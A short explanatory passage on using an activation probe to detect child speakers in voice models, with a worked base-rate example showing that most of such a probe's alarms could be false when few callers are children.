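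The child-voice results suggest that a probe on a voice model's activations might detect when the speaker is a child and trigger a caution. If the model can usually recognise a child when asked, its activations probably contain some trace of the child's age even when its reply doesn't take age into account. This is still a hypothesis, because VoxSafeBench and ParaBridge tested recognition by asking the models questions, not by reading their activations. A developer would also have to test the probe on recordings of real children, since a probe trained on synthetic voices might learn the quirks of the speech generator instead.

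Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if few callers are children. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 callers are children, and the probe detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of adults. It would flag 36 children and 48 adults, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. That may be accurate enough to justify adding a warning about a kitchen knife, but not ending the call.
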